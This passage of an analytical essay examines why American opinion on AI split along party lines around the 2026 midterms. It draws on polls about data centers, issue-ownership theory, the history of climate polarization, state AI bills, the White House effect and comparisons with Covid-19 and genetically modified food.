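In the strongly Republican counties with data centers, Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1%, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. If data centers were the cause, they seem to have led Republicans to stay home more than to switch to the Democrats. Humans First wants politicians to fear this issue, but it warns in its memo that the results show only an association. Developers may also choose places that were already changing politically.

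### How much AI mattered to voters

Hostility to data centers did not make AI a leading issue in the election. The answers differ enormously with the question.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |
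| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

In NBC's exit poll, 90% of respondents called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) nonetheless bases its argument on exit polls like this one. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican firm Cygnal, told Newsweek that AI came last when the firm gave voters a list of issues. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) found that the cost of living was the top motive in Navigator Research's poll of 3,000 midterm voters.

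TrueDot ran an experiment that explains part of the difference. It asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% ended up saying they had. OpenAI paid for the poll and would benefit if politicians thought the issue was unimportant, but both halves answered the same company's questions in the same week. The 24-point gap between the halves is a good reason to distrust the 56% figure.

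Voters can support regulating AI without ranking it as a top issue. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who chose their candidate because of prices may also approve if the winner regulates AI. Because so few voters put AI first, Noel's theory that the parties divide over whatever voters care about has not yet been tested much.

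### Whether anger about bills and land is worry about AI

Many people oppose data centers for reasons other than fear of AI, which makes their opposition weaker evidence about opinion on AI risk. In TrueDot's poll, 23% named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, 15% named harms from AI, 15% named strain on the power grid and 13% named water use. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also lists noise and land use as concerns.

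Lundry also cites a Stockton University poll in which 40% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in the country as a whole, 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A dangerous AI system would be no safer if developers trained it in another state, so people who oppose data centers only nearby are probably not acting on fear of AI. If everyone who opposed data centers nationally also opposed them in their own town, nearly two-fifths of the local opponents (25 of the 65 points) objected only to nearby ones. The rest may or may not have had AI in mind.

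Politicians also split by party more over data centers than over AI safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated members of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favor). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A voter who learned the parties' positions from the fight over data centers would overestimate how much their members of Congress disagree about AI safety.

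Concerns about bills and land explain only part of the anger. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. If people cared only about costs, a large enough payment should win many of them over. Some of Buchanan's focus group participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. In TrueDot's poll, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers themselves.

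That resentment about who gets to decide is the clearest populist element in the opposition, and it could turn into support for AI safety rules or remain a dispute over local building permits. To find out how much of the opposition is about AI, researchers could ask people whether they would accept a nearby data center guaranteed not to raise their bills, then ask the same question about a warehouse of the same size. People who accepted the warehouse but refused the data center would be the most likely to be worried about AI itself.

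## Which party came to own the issue

Democrats became the party of climate action during the 1990s, when the Clinton administration proposed taxes and treaties that Republicans could campaign against. Neither party owned AI as an issue in 2026. In most polls that let people choose neither party, a majority did, and the parties were nearly tied among the rest. Democrats led clearly in some polls from late September on, but the partisan gap on AI was already wide by then, so ownership can't explain how the gap opened. It could still widen it.

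### How ownership can sort opinion

The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in a 1996 article. He argued that a party comes to own an issue through its record of attention to it. Voters who watch one party work on a problem for years come to believe that it cares more about the problem and would handle it better. He distinguished this lasting reputation from a short-term "lease", which the opposition can gain when voters blame the government for a current failure.

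A party can own an issue without dividing the public over whether the problem is real. Many voters trust Democrats more on health care, for example, but Republicans also think hospital bills are too high. Ownership divides voters over the problem itself when they associate it with one party's solutions. The party that takes up the problem proposes the kind of solution it usually prefers. The other party's voters dislike that solution and can reject it more easily if the problem is exaggerated, so they begin to doubt the problem.

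The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In a small experiment they published in 2014, people read a scientific statement about rising temperatures, together with either a regulatory or a free-market solution. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the statement when the solution relied on the free market and 22% when it relied on regulation. The solution made no difference to Democrats.

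If voters came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause that leads to Democratic regulation, solution aversion would make Republicans less worried about AI risk. Republicans are indeed less worried than Democrats in 2026. But the same process could make Democrats less worried if the best-known remedy were one they dislike, such as putting advanced AI under military control.

### How climate became a Democratic cause

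Jeffrey Heninger's history of American environmentalism, written for the research group AI Impacts, begins with a period when conservative leaders supported environmental treaties. The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and Ronald Reagan praised it as a model of cooperation. Reagan's administration also helped design the UN body that reports on climate science. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush backed the UN's framework convention on climate change, and the Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

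Heninger thinks two sets of alliances ended this agreement. The first linked environmentalists and climate scientists to Democrats. Gore had studied under Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to research global warming, and as a congressman he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the hot, dry summer of 1988, environmental groups made climate change a central cause, partly because it connected their older concerns about forests, air pollution and energy. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that treating global warming as real would be the right policy even if the theory was wrong, because it would save energy. A Republican who heard that could reasonably suspect that supporters had chosen the policy first and then used global warming to justify it.

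When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed the ticket. The following year, the new administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, even though those also emit little carbon. The administration granted further exemptions to win over particular industries, which weakened the tax and encouraged other industries to ask for the same. The administration finally settled for a small tax on gasoline.

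Supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Republicans also benefited from a backlash against a ban on assault weapons and from Newt Gingrich's national campaign, so Heninger does not claim that the tax decided the election. But Republicans had learned that opposing a climate policy could help them win.

The second alliance was between fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks. The companies' money had not yet gone overwhelmingly to Republicans. They had founded a lobbying group in 1989, but for several years only one major think tank, the Marshall Institute, regularly published climate skepticism. Most of the others had no public position until about 1996. The Clinton administration's unpopular proposals gave the companies and their allies something specific to attack. Heninger is unsure whether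 the think tanks led Republican politicians towards skepticism or followed them.

In December 1997, five months after the unanimous Senate resolution against exempting developing countries, Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations on a treaty to limit emissions. The resulting Kyoto Protocol still exempted those countries. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the administration's campaign for the treaty. Overall support for action had not changed, but opinion had sorted by party, with strong Democrats moving towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moving away from it.

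The order of events fits Heninger's account. The alliances formed between the 1980s and 1997, and the gap between the parties in Gallup's polls on whether warming had begun opened only after that. But the gap grew most between 2001 and 2008, when Gore was out of office and the companies' lobbying group had disbanded. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out only in 2006. If party ownership of the issue opened the gap, other causes probably did much to widen it.

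### Whether it could have gone differently

Heninger concludes that the split was not inevitable, because decision makers in the environmental movement, the industry and both parties could have chosen other allies. An online critic who reviewed his report as if for an academic conference would have rejected it for claiming too much. The critic found it fairly plausible that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame, but saw little evidence about the movement's own choices. In the critic's view, Heninger had not shown that Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance in the early 1990s, or that environmentalists had ignored them. The critic also objected that he had not described what the movement should have done instead and what would have followed, and doubted that it could have produced a Republican counterpart to Gore.

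The critic's rival explanation was that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had opposed interests and were each strong enough to win a major party's backing. They clashed in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed policies that would cost the companies a lot of money. This would explain why Gore's hearings in the 1980s did not divide the public, which Heninger's account leaves unclear.

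To show that the split could have been avoided, Heninger relies mainly on two comparisons. Republicans supported environmental treaties in the 1980s without giving up their belief in small government, and in countries such as Britain, France and South Korea, the environment has not divided the parties as it has in the United States. These comparisons are good evidence that conservative ideology alone doesn't produce a split, but weaker evidence that Americans could have avoided one, because the other cases lacked conditions that may have mattered. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, so supporting it required little of Republicans. France and South Korea have no fossil-fuel industry as powerful as America's. Australia, which has a large one, is also sharply divided over climate policy.

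The rival explanation, a clash of interests, is also incomplete. It explains why there was a fight but not why the fight followed party lines, since coal had Democratic defenders too, such as Robert Byrd. The alliances Heninger describes could plausibly explain why most of the industry's allies ended up in one party.

Heninger's strongest claim is that environmentalists could have kept the issue bipartisan by working with Republicans. John McCain is a partial test of this, since he co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions and still supported a cap when he became the Republican nominee for president in 2008. By then the partisan gap was already wide, and one prominent ally was not enough to make the issue bipartisan. Heninger could answer that the movement needed many such allies ten years earlier, but nobody tried that, so his answer can't be tested.

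Heninger and his critic also disagree about whether bipartisanship would have helped. Heninger argues that after the split, the movement won fewer major laws and each new president reversed the last one's policies. His critic suspects that without Gore neither party would have done much about climate change. Gore nearly became president in 2000, so backing him may have been a sensible gamble even though it failed.

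### Advice for AI safety advocates

Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds. His main advice is to build alliances with politicians, their staff and think tanks in both parties, and to keep doing so after a split begins, because a partisan gap can always get worse. He also advises advocates to

- avoid proposing badly designed laws, because a defeat gives opponents something to rally against
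- stay out of unrelated causes
- work on local issues, where people often cooperate across party lines
- be honest about uncertainty, and keep claims about the facts separate from policy demands.

The fight over data centers only partly supports the advice on local issues. Voters in Republican and Democratic towns restricted data centers by similar margins, as Heninger would expect. But Republicans and Democrats in Congress were further apart on data centers than on AI safety, so a local issue can become partisan once national politicians adopt it.

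A later essay, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, develops the point about unrelated causes. Its author imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would wonder how worried she really was. The author accepts that AI safety needs politics, because only governments can license developers or sign treaties, but thinks the movement's public figures should keep their other opinions to themselves. The author also argues that safety organizations should take no position on other issues and that the movement should deliberately seek champions on the left and the right.

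The essay's own account of climate change weakens this advice. Heninger gives two main reasons for the partisan split: climate policy threatened powerful industries, and the proposed solutions resembled what the left already wanted. Activists could not have removed either by staying quiet about other subjects. Environmental groups now take positions on social justice, but Heninger also acknowledges that it is unclear how much they did so when the split began. Advocates lose little by staying silent on other issues, and doing so may stop some Republicans from dismissing them, but there is no good evidence that it would have kept climate bipartisan.

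Some readers rejected the goal. One argued that the left already wants to restrict AI, and that safety advocates who avoided the left had ended up working for the companies they feared. The author replied that many on the left regard AI as a scam rather than a powerful technology, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis are seriously concerned about it. The author added that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2029, so anyone who expects dangerous AI soon needs some of them as allies. That argument became weaker when Democrats won Congress in November.

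### What made early AI bills partisan

State legislators were passing AI laws before either party had a national position, so their debates show what first divided them. In *How new issues become polarized* (2026), the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff combined a survey of legislators with a study of four state laws. They identified four things that can trigger a partisan response:

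- how supporters define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- who speaks for and against it
- which policy "subsystem" the bill belongs to.

A subsystem is the set of legislators, agencies and lobby groups that usually handle one policy area, such as criminal justice or education, along with their established ways of arguing. AI touches many areas, so a bill's supporters can often choose which subsystem handles it. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping".

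In 2019, for example, an Idaho bill on court software ran into the usual disputes over criminal justice. Some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. The bill, sponsored by Representative Chaney, a Republican, originally required proof that such software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the software was biased against any nationality, and a defense lawyers' group said that cash bail was the real injustice. The bill only narrowly passed its committee.

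The bill's supporters then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This made the bill about how the government uses technology, which the parties had not fought over. Chaney dropped the requirement to prove the software was unbiased and kept a rule letting the public inspect it. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously.

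The American Bail Coalition, whose member companies lose business when courts release people without bail, helped draft the bill. An industry threatened by AI can therefore lead Republicans to support AI regulation.

The four laws compare as follows.

| Law | What it did | Main argument | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened courts' risk software to inspection | Transparency | Unanimous |
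| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Required consent before AI reviewed job interviews, then reports on applicants' race | Privacy, then bias | Bipartisan, then some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination | Racial bias | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Several social and ethical risks | Republicans divided |

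The two Colorado laws are the most useful comparison because they came a year apart in the same state. The 2022 law was stricter yet won more Republican votes, so strict rules don't always produce a party-line vote. But the laws also differed in several other ways, and nobody can tell which difference changed the Republicans' votes. Insurance associations and civil rights groups fought over the first, with no academics present. Six academics supported the second, and the technology's developers had little lobbying experience.

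Racial justice was already a Democratic issue, and AI bills became partisan when they were about race. A party can therefore come to own AI as an issue if politicians link it to something the party already owns. In 2026, politicians often linked AI to electricity, water and land in the fight over data centers. If voters come to think of AI as an environmental problem, Democrats could own the issue without doing much about AI itself.

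The survey is weaker evidence than the case studies. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and only 129 offices (about 2%) replied. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 18 points when opinion is evenly divided.

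Some gaps were larger. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Democrats were also much more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits of police use of AI (51% to 18%) and military use of autonomous weapons (65% to 29%). By contrast, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The sample was so small that the true gap on this question could have been above 20 points, so the 6-point gap is weak evidence of agreement.

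The researchers suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats might support a light rule, such as a requirement to tell job applicants about AI, as a first step, while Republicans might support it to prevent stricter rules. The public's apparent agreement in 2026 may be similar. Majorities of both parties said the government had done too little about AI, but few pollsters asked what it should do.

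### Which party voters trust on AI

Pollsters measure ownership by asking which party would handle an issue better, and their results on AI have differed. NBC News polled registered voters in late February and early March and found Republicans ahead by one point (*Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, 2026). In YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, Republicans led by about 2 points in December 2025, and the parties were level in June 2026.

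Four more polls followed in the autumn. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, and Labow reports AP-NORC's figures from late September. Democrats had larger leads in polls by Quinnipiac University Poll (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026) and Navigator Research (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

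The last column of the table leaves out everyone who did not pick a party.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Picked neither party | Democrats' share among those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 47 |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 19 | 20 | 61 | 49 |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 17 | 17 | 66 | 50 |
| New York Times/Siena, from Rothschild, September 2026 | 40 | 42 | 18 | 49 |
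| AP-NORC, from Labow, September 2026 | 23 | 21 | 56 | 52 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 42 | 29 | 29 | 59 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 32 | 23 | 45 | 58 |

The share who picked neither party ranges from 18% to 66%, probably in large part because the pollsters offered different answers. YouGov let people say that both parties were about the same or that they weren't sure, and two-thirds did. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party. Quinnipiac's interviewers recorded "no difference" only if a voter volunteered it, so many people with no real preference probably named a party. Few people in the New York Times/Siena poll picked neither party, probably because the pollsters also pressed people to choose.

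A poll that presses people to choose a party can show one party leading on AI even when the voters who have a view are evenly split. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 20 trust Democrats more on AI, 20 trust Republicans more and 60 have no view. The poll offers only the two parties, and 40 of those 60 name the party they generally prefer. If 25 of them name Democrats and 15 name Republicans, Democrats lead by 45% to 35%, and the whole 10-point lead comes from people who had no view on which party to trust on AI.

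Few respondents in either poll avoided choosing a party, so non-answers cannot explain why the New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a 2-point lead and Quinnipiac gave Democrats a 13-point lead. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 15-point difference. If each pollster interviewed 1,000 voters and weighting cut the effective sample sizes by about half, the margin of error on the difference between the two leads would be roughly 11 points.

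Quinnipiac's sample does not seem to have been much more Democratic than the other poll's, because the two gave similar results on other issues. Democrats led on the economy by 7 points in one poll and 6 in the other, and on immigration by 7 and 3. The disagreement was specific to AI and could come from the wording, since voters may answer differently when asked which party they trust than when asked which would do a better job.

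It could also reflect events. The New York Times/Siena results came out on September 15, a day after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, so most or all of the interviews took place before that remark. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage on September 22, a week before Quinnipiac published its poll. This would fit a real shift towards Democrats in the second half of September. But AP-NORC, whose interviews were still under way on September 28, found Democrats only 2 points ahead, and no pollster asked the same question before and after Trump's remark.

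The names in the question can also change the result. Navigator Research asked about "Trump and Republicans" in a month when 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved, which may have lowered the Republican figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center named two politicians and no parties, asking whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump if she had been president (*AI Topline*, 2026). On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better.

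That 65-point difference is weak evidence that AI has become partisan, because the question mostly measured loyalty to a candidate. The difference was the smallest among the survey's eight subjects. On immigration, inflation and the economy, it was 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. NBC asked about the parties during the same weeks and found them almost tied.

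Some age groups may be closer to favoring one party on AI than the public as a whole is. In the New York Times/Siena poll, voters under 30 trusted Democrats more on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 trusted Republicans more by 15. Younger voters favor Democrats on most issues, so their preference may have little to do with AI. If it is specific to AI and lasts, Democratic ownership of the issue could grow as these voters replace older ones.

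### AI compared with the environment

In YouGov's June poll, 46% said Democrats handled the environment better and 21% said Republicans did. On AI, 17% chose each party. The best sign of ownership is how people outside the Democratic Party answered. Independents preferred Democrats on the environment by 43% to 11%, and only 54% of Republicans named their own party. In a July Pew survey, Democrats led by 14 points on environmental policy, while 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI (Daniller, Cerda et al., 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

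Even in Navigator Research's poll, where Democrats led on AI, 44% of respondents trusted neither party on the issue or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. In the NBC poll, each party's share on AI was lower than either party's share on any other issue.

Democrats also gained less on AI than on most other subjects as Trump became less popular during the first half of 2026. Between YouGov's December and June polls, their position relative to Republicans improved by 9 points on the economy, 12 on inflation and 6 on the environment, but by only 3 on AI, which is well within the margin of error.

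The NBC poll is the best evidence that ownership did not cause the partisan gap, because it measured both among the same voters. It found that 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively, compared with 33% of Republicans, but neither party led on which would handle AI better. Annenberg found its 24-point partisan gap over regulation in the same weeks. Voters can evidently divide by party on AI before either party owns the issue. Ownership could still have played a larger role on climate, where the gap took much longer to develop.

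The Democratic leads of late September and October may be the start of lasting ownership or only a temporary advantage, which Petrocik called a lease. A party that opposes an unpopular president tends to gain on many issues at once, and loses the advantage when it takes office. Lasting ownership requires a record on the issue, which Democrats have hardly begun to build. Their likely candidates for 2028 talk about technology more often, but Rothschild found the party "all over the map" on what to do about AI.

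Control of Congress gives Democrats their first chance to build that record. If they pass a popular law with Republican votes, they could come to own the issue without giving Republicans much reason to dismiss the problem. If their first major AI bill instead resembles the BTU tax, with confusing rules, many exemptions and a public defeat, Republicans will have a specific Democratic solution to campaign against.

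## Other explanations for the widening gap

Democrats could have become more worried about AI than Republicans for reasons mostly unrelated to the five drivers. The White House effect is large enough on other issues that it could have produced the whole gap on AI regulation. Differences in education, age and occupation could explain the small gaps on AI but not the large ones. The histories of Covid-19 and genetically modified food suggest that party cues and partisan media divide the public more than industry money or populist anger does. Surveys in other countries find little left-right division over AI, but they are a weak test of the drivers.

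### The White House effect

A change of president can change how much people worry about AI in at least three ways. Voters who trust the president expect the government to keep a danger under control. Some people use polls to praise or criticize the president, so a Democrat who rarely thinks about AI may say the government has done too little because Trump runs it. Policy also changes. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so someone who always wanted its rules could sincerely be satisfied under Biden and dissatisfied under Trump.

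Opinion on government surveillance is a similar case. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) compares a poll taken under George W. Bush with one taken under Barack Obama. The table gives the percentage in each who called surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) acceptable.

| | January 2006 (Bush) | June 2013 (Obama) |
|---|---|---|
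| Democrats | 36 | 64 |
| Republicans | 75 | 52 |
| Gap | −39 | 12 |
| All adults | 51 | 56 |

The national figure hardly changed while the parties swapped positions. But Kennedy (2013), in *Debunking the “partisan shifts” on surveillance*, objected that the polls described different programs. The 2006 question was about listening to calls and reading emails without court approval, and the 2013 question was about tracking calls under secret court orders. The milder description may have won over some Democrats. Why it would have put off Republicans is less clear, unless they minded that the later program covered millions of people and not just terrorism suspects.

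The 2013 gap was also less than a third the size of the earlier one. If control of the White House were the only cause, the two gaps should have been roughly equal in size and opposite in direction. Good Authority's *Partisanship in Everything* (2013) attributes the small gap to support for the program from politicians in both parties. Party cues therefore seem to have limited the White House effect.

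Gallup's polls on the environment avoid the wording problem because they repeat the same questions every March. Yi and Brenan report in *More Americans Think U.S. Doing Too Little on Environment* that the share of Democrats who said the government was doing too little rose from 70% in 2024 to 91% in 2025, after Trump returned to office. The Republican share fell from 28% to 22%, so the gap grew from 42 points to 69.

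That increase is larger than the 22-point gap the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. If opinion on AI regulation responds to a change of president as strongly as opinion on environmental protection does, the White House effect alone could account for the gap.

The partisan gap on AI may not respond that strongly to a change of president. In Annenberg's earlier survey, people saw less difference between Trump and Kamala Harris on AI regulation than on any other subject in the survey, and people who see no difference between presidents have less reason to change their answer when a new one takes office. The effect also varies from one president to the next. According to Gallup (2017), the share of Democrats who thought the environment was improving fell from 40% to 22% when Trump first took office, but Democrats'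 ratings of the environment's quality hardly changed when Obama took office.

Trends in AI opinion only partly fit the White House effect. Republicans became less concerned about AI in daily life between Pew Research Center's 2023 and 2025 surveys, as the effect predicts. But three-quarters of the rise in Democrats' concern since 2021 had occurred by 2023, while Biden was president. Local officials' views don't fit well either. In surveys by Hatz and colleagues, Democratic officials supported regulating AI more than Republican officials did in both 2022 and 2023, although their own party would have done the regulating.

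### What would happen under a Democratic president

The next president takes office in January 2029. If that president is a Democrat, the explanations for the gap predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction for the following year |
|---|---|
| White House effect | Democrats worry less and Republicans worry more, whatever the president says about AI |
| Party cues | Each party's voters follow their leaders, so the gap lasts if Democratic leaders keep warning and Republican leaders keep reassuring |
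| Companies as partisan symbols | The gap shrinks if AI companies become close to the new administration |
| Issue ownership | The gap lasts or grows if Democrats have built a record on AI |
| Education, age and occupation | Nothing changes suddenly |

A Democratic president who kept warning about AI would provide a much better test than one who promoted it, because promotion would make it hard to separate the White House effect from party cues, both of which would reassure Democrats. If Democrats became less worried despite the warnings, that would be good evidence for the White House effect. If a Republican wins in 2028, the test will have to wait at least four more years.

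Two of Gallup's questions on the environment show what the results might look like. In 2024, 43% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said the environment was getting better. In 2025, 5% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans did, so the gap reversed. Under presidents of both parties, Democrats have been much more likely than Republicans to say the government is doing too little, and only the size of that gap changes. It grew after Trump's return and has remained large, and Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* puts it at 68 points in 2026.

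If the gap on AI reverses under a Democratic president, most of it was probably a reaction to Trump. If it shrinks but Democrats remain clearly more worried, some lasting sorting has taken place. The partisan gap on Pew's question about confidence in the government to regulate AI already reversed once, between 2024 and 2026, so it is the most likely to reverse again.

### Education, age and occupation

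Democrats and Republicans differ in many ways besides politics, and some of those differences affect how people see AI. *The Politics of AI*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, shows how much they can affect the partisan gap in using AI at work at least a few times a week.

Bloom and Makridis analyzed the gap using 34,749 answers that 17,369 workers gave Gallup in 2024 and 2025. They estimated how much more likely Democrats were to be frequent users than similar Republicans.

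| Characteristics held constant | Democrats' lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| None except the date of the survey | 4.8 points |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 points |
| Education | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these | −2.1 points |

Education explains most of the gap, and the paper's figures show why. Among these workers, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, while 23% and 30% had some college education. Graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than workers who never went to college, and those with some college were 5.3 points more likely. The difference that education alone should produce is therefore

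16.2 × (0.57 − 0.30) + 5.3 × (0.23 − 0.30) = 4.0 points.

Subtracting this from the raw gap of 4.8 points leaves the 0.8 points in the table.

By the same arithmetic, education can't explain the largest gaps in worry. If the parties' 27-point difference in college degrees were the only cause of Annenberg's 22-point gap, graduates would have to be about 81 points more likely than other people to say the government has done too little. No poll has found a difference close to that. Education could plausibly explain the smallest gaps, since a 19-point difference between graduates and others would be enough to produce the 5-point gap on whether AI will harm the country.

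Age probably contributes little to the gap on regulation, because age groups differed much less than the parties did in Annenberg's summer survey. Sex probably contributes little too. Women made up 54% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in the Gallup data, and they tend to worry more about AI than men do, but not by enough for a 14-point difference in the share of women to matter much.

Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the large gaps of 2026, but several researchers did similar work earlier. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024, when Biden was president. They measured concern about eight possible developments, such as election fakes, robot caregivers and conscious machines, on a scale from 1 to 7. With other characteristics held constant, Republicans scored 0.04 points higher than Democrats, a difference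 too small to distinguish from chance. Women scored 0.27 points higher than men, and people who had used tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than those who hadn't.

This result is weaker evidence against a party effect than it looks, because Palm and colleagues also controlled for people's trust in science and whether they thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. Suppose Republican leaders persuade their voters to trust Silicon Valley, and this trust makes them worry less about AI. A researcher who compares only people with equal trust in Silicon Valley will then find no difference between the parties, even though the leaders caused one. Eichen and colleagues' control for ideology has the same weakness. Age, education and occupation are safer controls because party leaders can't easily change them. Hatz and colleagues controlled for age, education, gender and race, and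 still found party differences among local officials.

The survey from May 2024 also provides weak evidence of the White House effect. Democrats expected slightly better results from AI than Republicans did, though the difference was not quite significant. By October 2025, with Trump in office, Republicans were the more optimistic party. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats called AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. The two surveys used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

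Timing is the best argument against a purely demographic explanation. The parties' levels of education and mix of occupations change slowly, but Pew's gap in concern disappeared in two years. The partisan gap in fear of losing one's own job changed even faster. In the Gallup data for 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought AI or other technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be chance. By the first quarter of 2026 the gap was 4.2 points, and *The Politics of AI* identifies this as the only difference that education and occupation do not explain.

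A combination of demographics and new technology is more plausible. If AI suddenly improves at office work, graduates have more reason to worry than they did a year earlier, which raises average worry more among Democrats than Republicans because more Democrats are graduates. Brookings finds that the places most exposed to AI are mostly urban and have many office workers, and cautions that any political pattern may be a by-product of where people work. Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a more recent poll that fits this explanation, in which graduates worry more about losing work to AI than people without degrees. But for education alone to produce the poll's 14-point partisan gap, graduates would have to be about 52 points more worried than people without degrees.

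### Covid-19 and genetically modified food

If the five drivers cause partisan sorting, they should be common on issues that divided the parties and rare on issues that didn't. Covid-19 is a good example of an issue that divided them. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) surveyed 3,000 adults about health behavior, worries and government policy between March 20 and 23, 2020, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency. It found differences between the parties even after adjusting for where people lived and their demographics.

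Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 with smartphone location data. They found that the partisan split over COVID-19 lasted throughout that period, even among people at high risk of dying from the disease. This is a reason to doubt that firsthand experience of AI will bring Democrats and Republicans together. The surveys ended less than four weeks after Biden took office, too soon to show how the change of president affected the gap.

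According to polls cited in *A Social Cognitive Theory Approach to Understanding Parental Attitudes*, 42% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans called the coronavirus a severe health threat in October 2020. That 23-point gap is close to the 24-point gap YouGov found in September 2026 on whether the risks of AI are very serious. In September 2020, 80% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said they would accept a vaccine. The White House effect can't easily explain the vaccine gap, because Trump was promising a vaccine and his own voters were more reluctant to take it. They may have seen less need for it after hearing for months that the disease was mild.

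Party cues and partisan media were both strong during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Partisan Divergence in Fertility Change Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes Republican leaders and right-leaning outlets playing down the disease while Democratic leaders and left-leaning outlets presented it as a crisis. The other drivers were weaker at the start. Restrictions hurt many industries, such as airlines and restaurants, but none had spent years funding doubt about the virus. Neither party was already associated with the disease, since few Americans had heard of it three months earlier. Populist attacks on health officials became common, but mostly after the parties had begun to divide.

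Genetically modified (GM) food has almost the opposite history. American farmers have grown GM crops widely since the 1990s, and much of the public distrusts them. Yet in a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM food was worse for people's health than other food. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013), which surveyed about 1,000 Americans, found that conservatism and support for free markets strongly predicted rejection of climate science but did not predict opposition to GM food.

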